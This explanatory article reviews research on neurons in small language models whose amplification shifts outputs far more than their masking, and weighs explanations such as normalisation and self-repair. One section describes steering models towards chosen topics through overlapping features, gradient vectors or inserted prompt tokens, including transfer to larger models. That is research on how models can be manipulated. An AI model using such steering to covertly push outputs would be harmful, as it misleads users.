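# Disproportionately influential neurons in large language models

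## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does it mean to mask or amplify one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Internally, the model represents the text as long vectors of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms. Researchers call a single entry in one of these vectors a neuron, and its value for a given input its activation. Even small models have tens of thousands of neurons, and most of them contribute little on their own.

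A few neurons contribute far more than the rest. Researchers find them by changing the activation of one or a handful of neurons while the model runs and comparing the result with an unmodified run. Some groups report neurons that shift the output strongly when amplified but have little effect when masked. Others report neurons that a model needs to produce language at all. These groups study different vectors inside the model and measure effects differently, so their terms need to be defined before their findings are discussed.

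### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of blocks with the same layout. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers still use, has twelve blocks. For each token of the input it looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update that one block makes, here with r for the residual stream at one position:

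new r = r + attention output + feed-forward output

Each part of the block works on a rescaled copy of r, made by a normalisation step. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the 768 entries and divides by their standard deviation, while the Llama models divide the entries by their root mean square. Learned multipliers then adjust each entry. The copy has a standard overall size however large the entries of r have grown, and normalisation leaves r itself unchanged.

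Attention comes next and moves information between tokens. At every position, each attention head computes three shorter vectors from the normalised copy: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. A softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers summing to one) converts the comparisons into weights, and the head's result is the weighted average of those tokens' values. Another matrix combines the results of all heads into a vector of 768 numbers, which the block adds to the stream.

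The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, handles each position separately. After another normalisation, a matrix called the up-projection expands the 768 numbers to 3,072. A nonlinear function then acts on each of the 3,072 entries by itself, and the down-projection, the last weight matrix of the block, brings them back to 768 for addition to the stream. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models have a third matrix, the gate-projection. It also expands the vector, and the model multiplies its output, after the nonlinear function, entry by entry with the output of the up-projection. With x for the normalised copy, u for the wide middle vector, y for the block's output, and G, U and D for the gate-, up- and down-projections:

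u = act(Gx) ⊙ Ux

y = Du

In a model without a gate, u is act(Ux). After the final block, the model normalises the residual stream once more, multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score per token in the vocabulary, and applies a softmax (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). Every component takes its input from the residual stream, so *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel between layers and positions. A change to one number in it can therefore affect everything downstream.

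### Hidden units, output coordinates and single weights

Papers in this area intervene on different things, and several of them use the word "neuron" for what they intervene on. The arithmetic of the down-projection shows how the targets differ. Coordinate j of the block's output is a sum with one term for each entry of the wide middle vector:

yⱼ = Dⱼ₁u₁ + Dⱼ₂u₂ + … + Dⱼₘuₘ

A neuron in that wide middle layer is a hidden unit. Setting hidden unit i to zero removes the i-th term from all 768 sums. Setting output coordinate j to zero removes the j-th sum and leaves the other 767 unchanged. Setting the weight Dⱼᵢ to zero removes one term from one sum.

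| Target | What disappears when its value is zero | Extent in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit uᵢ | One unit's contribution to every output coordinate | 768 terms |
| Coordinate yⱼ of the block's output | Every unit's contribution to one coordinate, in one layer | 3,072 terms |
| Coordinate j of the residual stream | All that the embedding and the earlier layers have added to that coordinate | Everything up to that point |
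| Single weight Dⱼᵢ | One unit's contribution to one coordinate | 1 term |

Confusing weights with activations leads to bad comparisons. A weight is a fixed part of the model, so deleting it affects every later input until someone restores it, whereas an activation is computed anew for each input. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deliberately intervened on activations rather than weights. Zeroing a hidden unit's activation does have the same result as deleting its whole column of the down-projection. But deleting one weight from that column does not necessarily do less harm than deleting all of it, because the terms can offset each other and removing only one may leave the rest unbalanced.

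The number of neurons also depends on which vector is counted. A GPT-2 Small block has four times as many hidden units as output coordinates, so a figure such as "one neuron in a million" means little unless readers know which of the two was counted.

Hidden units also differ in theory from coordinates of the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so a single unit differs from an arbitrary combination of units. The residual stream has no such function. Normalisation aside, rotating its axes and the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's output unchanged, so in theory a single coordinate should have no special significance. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reported that the coordinates do differ from random directions in practice. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard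 training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

Two papers matter most for what follows. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, studied neurons with many meanings in GPT-2 Small and the smaller Pythia-70M. Their neurons are coordinates of activation vectors as wide as the token embedding, so they are output or residual-stream coordinates, not hidden units. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of neurons that a model cannot do without. They identify each neuron by its layer, its index and a matrix such as the down-projection, which could mean either an input to the matrix or an output from it. They probably mean outputs, since they list neurons of the up-, gate- and down-projections separately. In that case, a down-projection neuron is a coordinate of the feed-forward block's output.

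### Masking, amplifying and the alternatives

Both papers use the same basic intervention. During a forward pass, one run of the model from input to output, the experimenter replaces a neuron's activation a with a multiple of it:

a → βa

Masking and amplifying both multiply a neuron's activation by a scaling factor, β. Setting β to 0 masks the neuron, which many papers call zero ablation. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged, and values above 1 amplify it. A negative β reverses the activation's sign. Gong and colleagues used factors from 0 to 20, and Qin and colleagues used factors from −5 to 5. The model's weights stay the same, and later layers receive the changed activation as input. Scaling has no effect on a neuron whose activation is already zero for a given input.

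Zero looks like a neutral value but need not be one. If a neuron sits near 5 on almost every input, a zero hands the later layers a number that they never met in training. Researchers therefore also use two other replacements:

- Mean ablation puts in the neuron's average activation over a set of texts.
- Resample ablation puts in the activation that the same neuron has on a different input.

The choice can change the measured damage, as Morcos and colleagues noticed in image networks.

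### Measuring what the intervention did

The usual measure of damage is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average surprise per token. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(xₜ | all earlier tokens) )

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprises, the negative natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08. They average 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. On this text the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing evenly among four tokens.

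A tenfold rise would take the perplexity to 40 and the typical probability of the correct token from 1/4 to 1/40. Qin and colleagues express such changes as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the perplexities after and before masking, so 1 stands for a tenfold rise and 2 for a hundredfold one. Their threshold for catastrophic damage is 1. A model with a perplexity of 40 still does far better than chance, because an even guess over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a perplexity of 50,257. A perplexity above that means the model assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Because perplexity is an average, it can also hide how the damage is spread across tokens. In the four-token text, a tenfold fall in every probability produces the same perplexity as a ten-thousandfold fall in just one of them.

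Perplexity requires a text whose continuation is known, and it measures only how much probability the correct tokens lost. A shift in the next-token distribution is broader and includes any change an intervention makes to the probabilities, whether or not it makes them worse. For example, if some probability moves from "Rome" to "London" as the next word after "They flew to", the distribution has shifted without becoming wrong.

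To measure a shift toward a particular concept, Gong and colleagues choose a set of target tokens that belong to it. Their simpler measure adds up the probabilities of those tokens. Their main measure also counts tokens similar to the targets. It multiplies each token's probability by the similarity between that token's embedding and the closest target embedding, then sums the results. They then report the relative change. Suppose a model gives 0.9 probability to a token with similarity 0.2, and 0.1 to a target token, whose similarity to itself is 1. The score is 0.28. If an intervention changes both probabilities to 0.5, the score rises to 0.6, an increase of 114 per cent. The same change might barely affect perplexity or make it much worse, depending on which token was correct.

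### Counting the features of a neuron

Many neurons help represent several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. For example, a neuron that is active for cats may also be active for cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, which is a combination of many neurons. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but five can be spaced 72 degrees apart if some overlap is tolerable. The overlap causes little trouble as long as the features seldom occur together. When they do, the presence of one feature distorts the measured value of another, which researchers call interference.

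A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover these directions by rewriting an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. It has an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation vector a, the encoder computes the feature vector f and the decoder computes a reconstruction ā:

f = Act(W_enc · a + b_enc)

ā = W_dec · f + b_dec

The W's are matrices and the b's are offsets that training adjusts. Act is a function that sets most entries of f to zero, for instance by zeroing negative values or keeping only the largest few. Training minimises the squared difference between a and ā plus a penalty on active features, which pushes the network to reconstruct each activation accurately from few features. The SAEs that Gong and colleagues used have 32,768 features, while GPT-2 Small has a width of 768 and Pythia-70M has a width of 512. Each column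 of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature, and each entry in the column corresponds to one neuron.

This makes it possible to count. Scale a feature's column to length one, look up the entry for a given neuron, and treat the two as connected if the entry is large enough. Gong and colleagues set the bar at a connection weight of 0.2, for which the column entry is the natural reading. A direction spread evenly over 768 neurons would have entries of only about 0.04, so 0.2 is a demanding bar. It also means that one feature can connect to at most 24 neurons, because the squares of the entries add up to one. The reverse does not hold, and nothing in the geometry stops hundreds of features from leaning on the same neuron. ("Super-neuron" is the authors' name for a neuron with more than 500 such connections.)

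The feature count depends on both the neuron and the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE may split "dog" into a separate feature for every breed, which inflates the count, so Gong and colleagues merge features with similar meanings before counting. Even then, a different SAE could give a different total.

### Earlier work on single units

Researchers studied single units before transformers became the dominant architecture. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent for all 4,096 together. Holding it at a fixed value made the generated reviews more positive or more negative, depending on the value.

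A year later Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks need such selective units. Image classifiers mostly did not, since many units that responded to a single class had minimal impact when ablated. Networks that had memorised random labels depended more on individual units than networks that had learned real structure. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, applied ablation to single dimensions of translation and language models. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) then compared ablation with shifting neurons towards the values typical of another grammatical category. In one test on Spanish gender, the error rate was 1 per cent after ablating 50 neurons and 49 per cent after shifting the same 50.

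## How were super-neurons found, and what happens when they are amplified or masked?

Gong, Lai and Song (2025) found super-neurons in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, a study mainly about whether someone could push a language model towards a topic through features that seem unrelated to it. They expected this to work because unrelated features overlap in a model's activations. The overlap is uneven, since some neurons take part in many features and others in hardly any. Gong and colleagues therefore added an experiment on individual neurons to test whether the output is more sensitive to those with many features. They published the revised study, with James Evans as an additional author, at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 under the title *Signal in the Noise*.

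### Counting the features of each neuron

The count starts from existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gong and colleagues chose GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M because Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, had SAEs for the main parts of every layer of both. Each SAE has 32,768 features and covers one vector in one layer, so neuron 50 in the output of one feed-forward block and neuron 50 in the output of the next are different neurons with separate counts.

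The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a short description of each feature from the texts that activate it most. One feature on Neuronpedia, for example, has the description "SQL commands".
2. A clustering algorithm merges features whose descriptions have similar meanings. It starts with every feature in a cluster of its own and keeps joining the closest clusters until no two are similar enough. In the neuron experiment the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.4.
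3. For each cluster, the researchers take the three neurons that align with it most strongly.
4. They discard every connection with a strength below 0.2.
5. They count the clusters that remain connected to each neuron. A neuron with more than 500 is a super-neuron.

The total depends on these settings. The first version of the paper describes a clustering threshold of 0.5, and lowering it to 0.4 merges more features and leaves fewer clusters to count. The total also depends on the descriptions, because they determine which features merge. As a check, Gong and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the features of one attention layer in Pythia-70M, and the similarities between features were much the same. They then repeated their steering experiments with the new descriptions, but not the neuron experiment.

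The limit of three neurons per cluster is harder to justify. Gong and colleagues attribute it to the SAEs' "sparsity setting of 3", but sparsity in an SAE controls how many features are active at once, not how many neurons contribute to a feature's direction. The limit more likely comes from Neuronpedia, where each feature page has a "Neuron Alignment" table with exactly three rows. Up to 24 neurons could pass the 0.2 threshold for a single feature, so the limit may exclude a fourth-ranked neuron that also passes.

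### Which vector the neurons belong to

Neuronpedia's pages support the earlier conclusion that these neurons are not hidden units. One Pythia-70M page with the right number of features covers the output of the first feed-forward block and lists neurons 156, 376 and 305, and another covers the residual stream and lists neurons 478, 125 and 499. All six numbers are below 512, the width of Pythia-70M's residual stream, whereas each of its feed-forward blocks has 2,048 hidden units. A page for GPT-2 Small, from a different SAE, lists neurons 481, 606 and 746, all below that model's width, 768.

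Judging by the same tables, the "connection strength" values appear to be entries in a decoder column of length one. The tables list each value with its share of the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the feature's direction. Neuron 156 has a value of 0.16, or 0.9 per cent, so the sum is about 18. A direction of length one would have roughly that sum if its 512 entries followed a bell curve. With 2,048 such entries, the sum would be about 36.

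A super-neuron is one coordinate of an attention output, a feed-forward output or the residual stream. Masking a coordinate of the residual stream removes more than masking one in a single block's output. Gong and colleagues group neurons by number of connected clusters, not by type of vector. If one type is more common among super-neurons than among the other neurons, this could explain part of the difference between the groups.

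### How unusual are 500 connections?

Whether 500 features is a lot for one neuron depends on the average. If no features merge and every connection passes the threshold, each of the 32,768 features connects to three neurons, which makes 98,304 connections per SAE. That is an average of 128 per neuron across the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small, and 192 across the 512 coordinates of Pythia-70M. On these figures, a super-neuron would have about four times the average in GPT-2 Small and a little over two and a half times the average in Pythia-70M, which is not extraordinary.

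The real averages must be much lower, because merging and the 0.2 threshold both remove connections. On the three Pythia-70M pages mentioned so far, the strongest alignments are 0.16, 0.11 and 0.15, so none of these features would connect to any neuron. Three pages are too few to estimate a rate, but the study's totals also support lower averages. Fewer than 5 per cent of the neurons in a layer are polysemantic by this count, or at most 38 out of 768 or 25 out of 512. Among neurons with any strong connection, more than a third connect to only one or two clusters.

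If one connection in ten survived, for instance, the average would fall to 13 connections in GPT-2 Small and 19 in Pythia-70M. A neuron with 500 connections would then have 39 times the average in GPT-2 Small and 26 times in Pythia-70M, and at most 19 neurons per SAE could have more than 500. Gong and colleagues do not say in their text how many super-neurons they found or why they chose 500 as the threshold.

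An SAE for a different model, Gemma 2B, shows how a single coordinate could have so many connections. Neuron 50 has the largest value in two of the SAE's features, with 0.28 in one that responds to phrases about alternative choices and 0.22 in one that responds to comparisons of rank or size. No other neuron exceeds 0.12 in either feature, so both would count as connections of neuron 50 only.

The number of features connected to a neuron does not by itself show that the neuron encodes hundreds of separate concepts, although Gong and colleagues describe super-neurons as "encoding" more than 500 features. A feature's direction can include a large entry for a neuron simply because that neuron tends to be strongly active whenever the feature is. An outlier dimension, which is a coordinate that is large on nearly every input, could therefore be connected to many features without distinguishing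 between them.

### Measuring a shift towards a neuron's own features

To test the neurons, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write unfinished sentences that particular tokens could plausibly continue. It wrote three for each token in the vocabulary, or about 150,000 prompts per model. One prompt for "harbor" was "The cruise ship slowly approached the bustling". The researchers then compared the next-token probabilities at scaling factors from 0 to 20 with those of an unmodified run.

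The outcome measure is the similarity-weighted sum of probabilities introduced earlier, which Gong and colleagues call weighted cosine similarity. The target tokens of a feature are the token that activates it most and the tokens whose embeddings are closest to that one. With T for this set, e for a token's embedding and pₜ for the probability of token t, the measure is

sₜ = the largest value of cos(eₜ, eₖ) for any token k in T

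c = Σ pₜ · sₜ

In the first version of the paper the sum covers only the ten most probable next tokens.

Suppose the targets are "Paris" and "London", and consider three possible next tokens:

| Next token | Similarity to the closest target | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| France | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Paris | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Before the intervention, c is 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.15. Afterwards it is 0.01 + 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.30. The measure has doubled although "Paris" is no more likely than before. The simpler measure, which Gong and colleagues call weighted overlap, counts only the target tokens and would not change here. They report the neuron experiment only with weighted cosine similarity.

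The measure records movement towards a neuron's own features, not damage. The number of targets may also distort comparisons between neurons. If the researchers pooled the targets of all the features connected to a neuron, a super-neuron would have far more targets than other neurons, and nearly every token would be close to one of them. Their description of the experiment does not make clear whether they pooled the targets or scored each feature separately.

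### What happened to the output

Neurons with more connected clusters generally had larger effects on the output. But masking certain super-neurons changed the output less than masking neurons with fewer features did, while amplifying those super-neurons often changed it far more.

Gong and colleagues present these results as box plots, with separate panels for masking and amplification in each of the two models. They give no effect sizes in the text. They call the effects of amplification "exponentially greater" but report no fitted curve, so they probably just mean "much greater". In the results, they attribute the asymmetry to "certain" super-neurons, which is a safer claim than the one in the discussion, where they attribute it to super-neurons as a class.

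Certain super-neurons had less influence than ordinary polysemantic neurons when masked but more when amplified. Some difference between the two interventions would be unsurprising in any neuron, because masking changes an activation by its own size, whereas multiplying it by 20 changes it by nineteen times as much. But every neuron received factors from the same range, so this difference does not by itself explain the change in ranking.

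The masking panels may also include results for neurons that were only weakened. Gong and colleagues describe factors between 0 and 1 as suppression, and they do not make clear whether these panels show results only for 0 or for the whole range. Including weakened neurons would make the effect of masking look smaller than it is. The experiment also does not compare super-neurons with other neurons that have equally large activations, so it cannot show whether the number of features matters or whether super-neurons simply have larger activations to multiply.

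In the first version of the paper, the researchers suggested that super-neurons "may serve as critical junctions in the semantic architecture". The masking result fits this poorly, because zeroing these neurons should have had a large effect if much of the model's processing depended on them.

### Steering through unrelated features

Most of the study concerns three other ways of steering a model. For each target feature, Gong and colleagues looked for features with dissimilar descriptions but overlapping directions, measuring interference by the cosine similarity between the directions. They first added a multiple of the interfering direction to the activations of the two small models. With a direction for certain surnames, for example, Pythia-70M became more likely to continue "In the next week, we will go to" with "Berlin" or "London". Pairs with more interference produced larger shifts.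 They then replaced the feature's direction with a gradient computed from a token that strongly activates it, which needs no SAE for the model being steered. Finally, they put such tokens in the prompt instead of editing the activations. To test transfer, they applied interfering features from the small models to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Gradient steering, with its strength tuned, brought relevant tokens into the ten most probable in over 95 per cent of cases for categories such as locations, names and emotions. Prompts transferred much less well, with no strong transfer in five of the eight categories. They did not run the super-neuron experiment on either larger model.

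The evidence for transfer through prompts weakened between the paper's first and revised versions. In the first, high-interference tokens brought a location into Llama's ten most probable tokens in 27.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 20.3 per cent for random tokens. For Gemma, the rates were 26.7 and 15.5 per cent. In the revised version, they were 20.8 and 18.2 per cent for Llama, and 12.7 and 10.7 per cent for Gemma. The lead over random tokens fell from 7.3 to 2.6 percentage points for Llama and from 11.2 to 2.0 for Gemma. The two versions are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed how they selected the tokens and a location now needed only to reach the top 30. The revised version also tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with rates of 28.2 and 24.5 per cent.

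Gradient steering had a high success rate, but Gong and colleagues tuned its strength for the greatest effect and acknowledge that this probably impaired the model substantially. They then cut the strength to a quarter and tested 174 location vectors on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 77.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Of the vectors, 149 lowered the accuracy and 25 raised it, and the researchers report an average reduction of 2.77 per cent. Some vectors reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent and still changed the predicted words. The researchers ran no such test for amplified super-neurons, so their study does not show how much general ability a model keeps when one of these neurons is twenty times as active as usual.

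Many of the overlaps between features have no obvious explanation in meaning. Gong and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini 459,229 overlapping pairs of features that occur in both small models. At least one of the two evaluators identified a plausible connection in only 27.7 per cent of the pairs. In a separate test, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to choose the more closely related of two pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the pair with more interference 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The overlaps therefore seem to reflect some weak associations. One pair joins "Beethoven" with expressions of frustration, which the researchers tentatively link to his deafness.

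Super-neurons could contribute to this overlap. For two directions d and d′ of length one, interference is the sum of the products of their entries:

cos(d, d′) = d₁d′₁ + d₂d′₂ + … + dₙd′ₙ

If two features both have an entry of 0.2 for the same neuron, that neuron adds 0.04 to their interference. A neuron with entries of this size in 500 directions would add 0.04 to the interference of all 124,750 pairs among them, but the study required a level of 0.4 for the shared pairs. To reach 0.4 through one neuron alone, both features would need entries of about 0.63. Gong and colleagues do not report how much of the interference in their experiments passes through super-neurons, so the link between the two parts of the study remains untested.

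### Limits of the evidence

Gong and colleagues name three limitations. SAEs with different sizes or training settings can produce different features. Each steering intervention used one feature in one layer, and combinations might have stronger effects. The researchers measured only next-token probabilities, mostly in two small models, and left the effects on longer tasks for later work.

The researchers identified super-neurons only in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They say they chose these models because they needed both pre-trained SAEs and access to the raw outputs. However, a larger model with suitable SAEs, Gemma-2-2B, was also available to them. They steer it with SAE features in an appendix but report no neuron experiment on it.

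Gong and colleagues released their code and evaluation scripts but withheld the list of directions shared between the small models, because they feared that others could use it for attacks. Counting the super-neurons again would not require that list, since the SAEs are public. No independent replication of the neuron experiment was known as of October 2026.

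## Why can amplifying a neuron do so much when masking it does so little?

Gong and colleagues report that super-neurons change the output far more when amplified than when masked. They also report that certain super-neurons rank below neurons with fewer features when masked, but above them when amplified. An explanation of one pattern need not explain the other.

The study does not test why either pattern occurs. Of the six explanations below, two are that later layers compensate for missing parts and that normalisation reduces the effect of losing them. Experiments directly support both, though not in super-neurons. The other four explanations are mainly inferred from arithmetic and from how transformers work.

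### The size of the step

Masking a neuron changes its activation a by −a, while multiplying the activation by 20 changes it by +19a. If the output responds in proportion, amplification has 19 times the effect of masking, in the opposite direction. This holds for any neuron, regardless of how many features it connects to.

The final softmax can make the gap between amplifying and masking look much wider. Suppose a neuron adds 0.2 to the score of a token with a probability of 1 per cent. Masking the neuron lowers the probability to 0.82 per cent, a relative fall of 18 per cent. Amplifying it by a factor of 20 adds another 3.8 to the score and raises the probability to 31 per cent, a relative increase of about 3,000 per cent. The neuron's effect on the score is exactly proportional to the scaling factor, but the relative change in probability is more than 160 times larger for amplifying than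 for masking.

Gong and colleagues also report relative changes. A quantity that cannot fall below zero can lose at most 100 per cent of its value but can gain far more. Their similarity-weighted measure has less room to grow than a single rare token's probability, because it usually starts well above zero. From 0.28, for example, it could rise by at most 257 per cent. Part of the reported asymmetry may still come from measuring changes in relative terms.

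Step size alone can't explain the change in ranking, because it multiplies every neuron's effect by the same number. Two neurons with masking effects of 1 and 2 would have amplification effects of 19 and 38. For the order to reverse, either the two neurons must respond differently to large steps, or the measure must treat them differently.

### What normalisation adds

Each block normalises its input, so a large change to one neuron also changes the relative size of everything else. As a simplified example, suppose a neuron contributes a vector of length 1 at right angles to a remainder of length 10, and normalisation divides the whole vector by its length. The right angle is exact for a coordinate of the residual stream, because coordinates are orthogonal by definition.

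| Scaling factor | Total length | Neuron's share after normalisation | Remainder's share | Turn from the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 5.7° |
| 1 | 10.05 | 0.100 | 0.995 | 0° |
| 20 | 22.36 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 57.7° |

Normalisation limits the amplified neuron's effect, so amplification turns the vector about ten times as far as masking does, rather than nineteen times. But normalisation also shrinks the rest of the vector, which carries the rest of the model's information. Amplification reduces that remainder's share from 0.995 to 0.447, a change about 110 times as large as the 0.005 increase from masking.

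The neuron in this example is nearly three times as large as a typical coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector. A neuron ten times smaller would turn the vector by 0.6 degrees when masked and 10.7 degrees when amplified, which is again close to the 19-to-1 ratio. Because of normalisation, amplifying a large neuron should disturb unrelated predictions, while amplifying a small one should mostly have a proportional effect.

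It could also reverse a ranking if a neuron were unusually large. A neuron as long as the whole remainder would turn the vector by 45 degrees when masked but by only 42 degrees when amplified, so it would have a larger effect than the neuron in the table under masking and a smaller one under amplification. This could produce the observed pattern if the less polysemantic neurons were much larger than the super-neurons. However, the turn from amplification starts to shrink only when a neuron exceeds about 22 per cent of the remainder's length, and at most 21 coordinates can be that large on one token.

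Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much normalisation softens the loss of an attention head. They started from the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's score if all later components keep their original outputs. With S for the number by which the final normalisation divides before the intervention and S′ for the number afterwards, the score changes by

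Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · Δdirect effect

Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S′ is smaller than S and the first term is positive. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21, less than half of what the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 per cent of tokens on which one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. In another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head's direct effect had been to raise it. Only the normalisation could have caused this, not a later component.

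Across many layers of several models, normalisation offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda advise against treating this figure as precise, because they had to limit individual values to between 0 and 100 per cent to get a usable average.

The formula also applies to amplification, although they did not test that. In the table's example, S/S′ falls to 0.45 when the neuron is twenty times as active, so a score of 15 that came entirely from the remainder would fall to 6.7. Normalisation therefore reduces the other scores when a neuron is amplified, but not when it is masked.

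### Neurons that are nearly silent

Masking a neuron changes very little when its activation is already close to zero. If super-neurons had activations near zero on most of the test sentences, this would explain why masking them had little effect.

But a quiet neuron's activation also stays small when amplified. Multiplying an activation of 0.01 by 20 raises it only to 0.2, so masking and amplifying a quiet neuron should both have small effects. Quietness can contribute to the asymmetry only if the output is extremely sensitive to the neuron, or if the neuron is quiet on most sentences and very active on a few. In the second case, masking would have little effect on the typical sentence, while amplification would produce a few extreme results.

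The super-neurons are less likely to have been completely inactive on the test sentences, because Gong and colleagues chose those sentences to suit the features under test. But they do not report activations from before the intervention, so readers cannot check how active the neurons were.

### Compensation by later layers

When an earlier component is removed, a later layer can change its output in a way that hides part of the effect. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays.

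Researchers measured the effect of individual attention and feed-forward layers in two ways for each prompt. They first calculated a layer's direct effect on the score of the most likely token. They then replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts, let the rest of the model respond, and measured how much the score changed. The second measure should normally be larger, since it includes damage to later layers that depend on the original output, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

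Masking can have little effect because later layers compensate in two ways. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less once the replaced attention layer had stopped raising it.

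Compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost score at middle layers. At layer 23, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. The relationship was weak in early layers, where replacing a layer did considerable damage even though its direct effect was close to zero. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, is not necessary for compensation, because this model was trained without it.

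Rushing and Nanda later found self-repair on ordinary text when single attention heads were removed, in models including GPT-2 Small and several from the Pythia family. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, from almost no repair to so much that the score ended up higher than before.

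They traced the repair to normalisation and to a small number of hidden units that cancel part of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later hidden unit responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 hidden units in the last layer offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The units responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

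*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this kind of correction also happens when nobody intervenes. The researchers compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their contributions. They also multiplied one layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2 and measured how the next layer responded. The more they amplified the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction, as if replacing it.

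Compensation therefore works in both directions for moderate steps. Patrawala and colleagues report that it starts to weaken beyond a factor of 2. If the same limit applied to single neurons, later layers could absorb masking, which is a step of −a, but not amplification, which is a step of +19a. The gap between their effects would then be wider than step size alone predicts.

Two things make it hard to apply this to super-neurons. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the correction in two model families, including GPT-2, and they did not test Pythia. All three studies also removed or scaled whole layers or attention heads, which are much larger than a single coordinate. Repair could explain the change in ranking only if later layers repaired super-neurons better than other neurons. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may be more robust to ablation, but nobody has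 compared the repair of super-neurons with that of less polysemantic neurons.

### Activations outside the range of training

Multiplying a neuron's activation by 20 can give it a value it never has on real text. Later layers learned to respond to ordinary values, and nothing in training determines how they respond to an extreme one. Rushing and Nanda make a similar point about ablation, which can also create combinations of activations that no input would produce, and warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the intervention. But zero is often closer to a neuron's normal range than twenty times its usual value, so the problem should usually be worse for amplification.

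The response may have a plateau, meaning that the output hardly changes while an activation stays within a certain range and changes abruptly once it leaves that range. Plateau width can differ between directions in activation space, and a direction is called sensitive if a comparatively small step along it changes the output a lot. A neuron with a wide plateau below its usual activation and a steep rise above it would respond weakly to masking and strongly to amplification, as reported. Unlike the step-size argument, this could also explain the change in ranking, if less polysemantic neurons have narrower plateaus. No measurement of super-neurons supports or rules out this idea.

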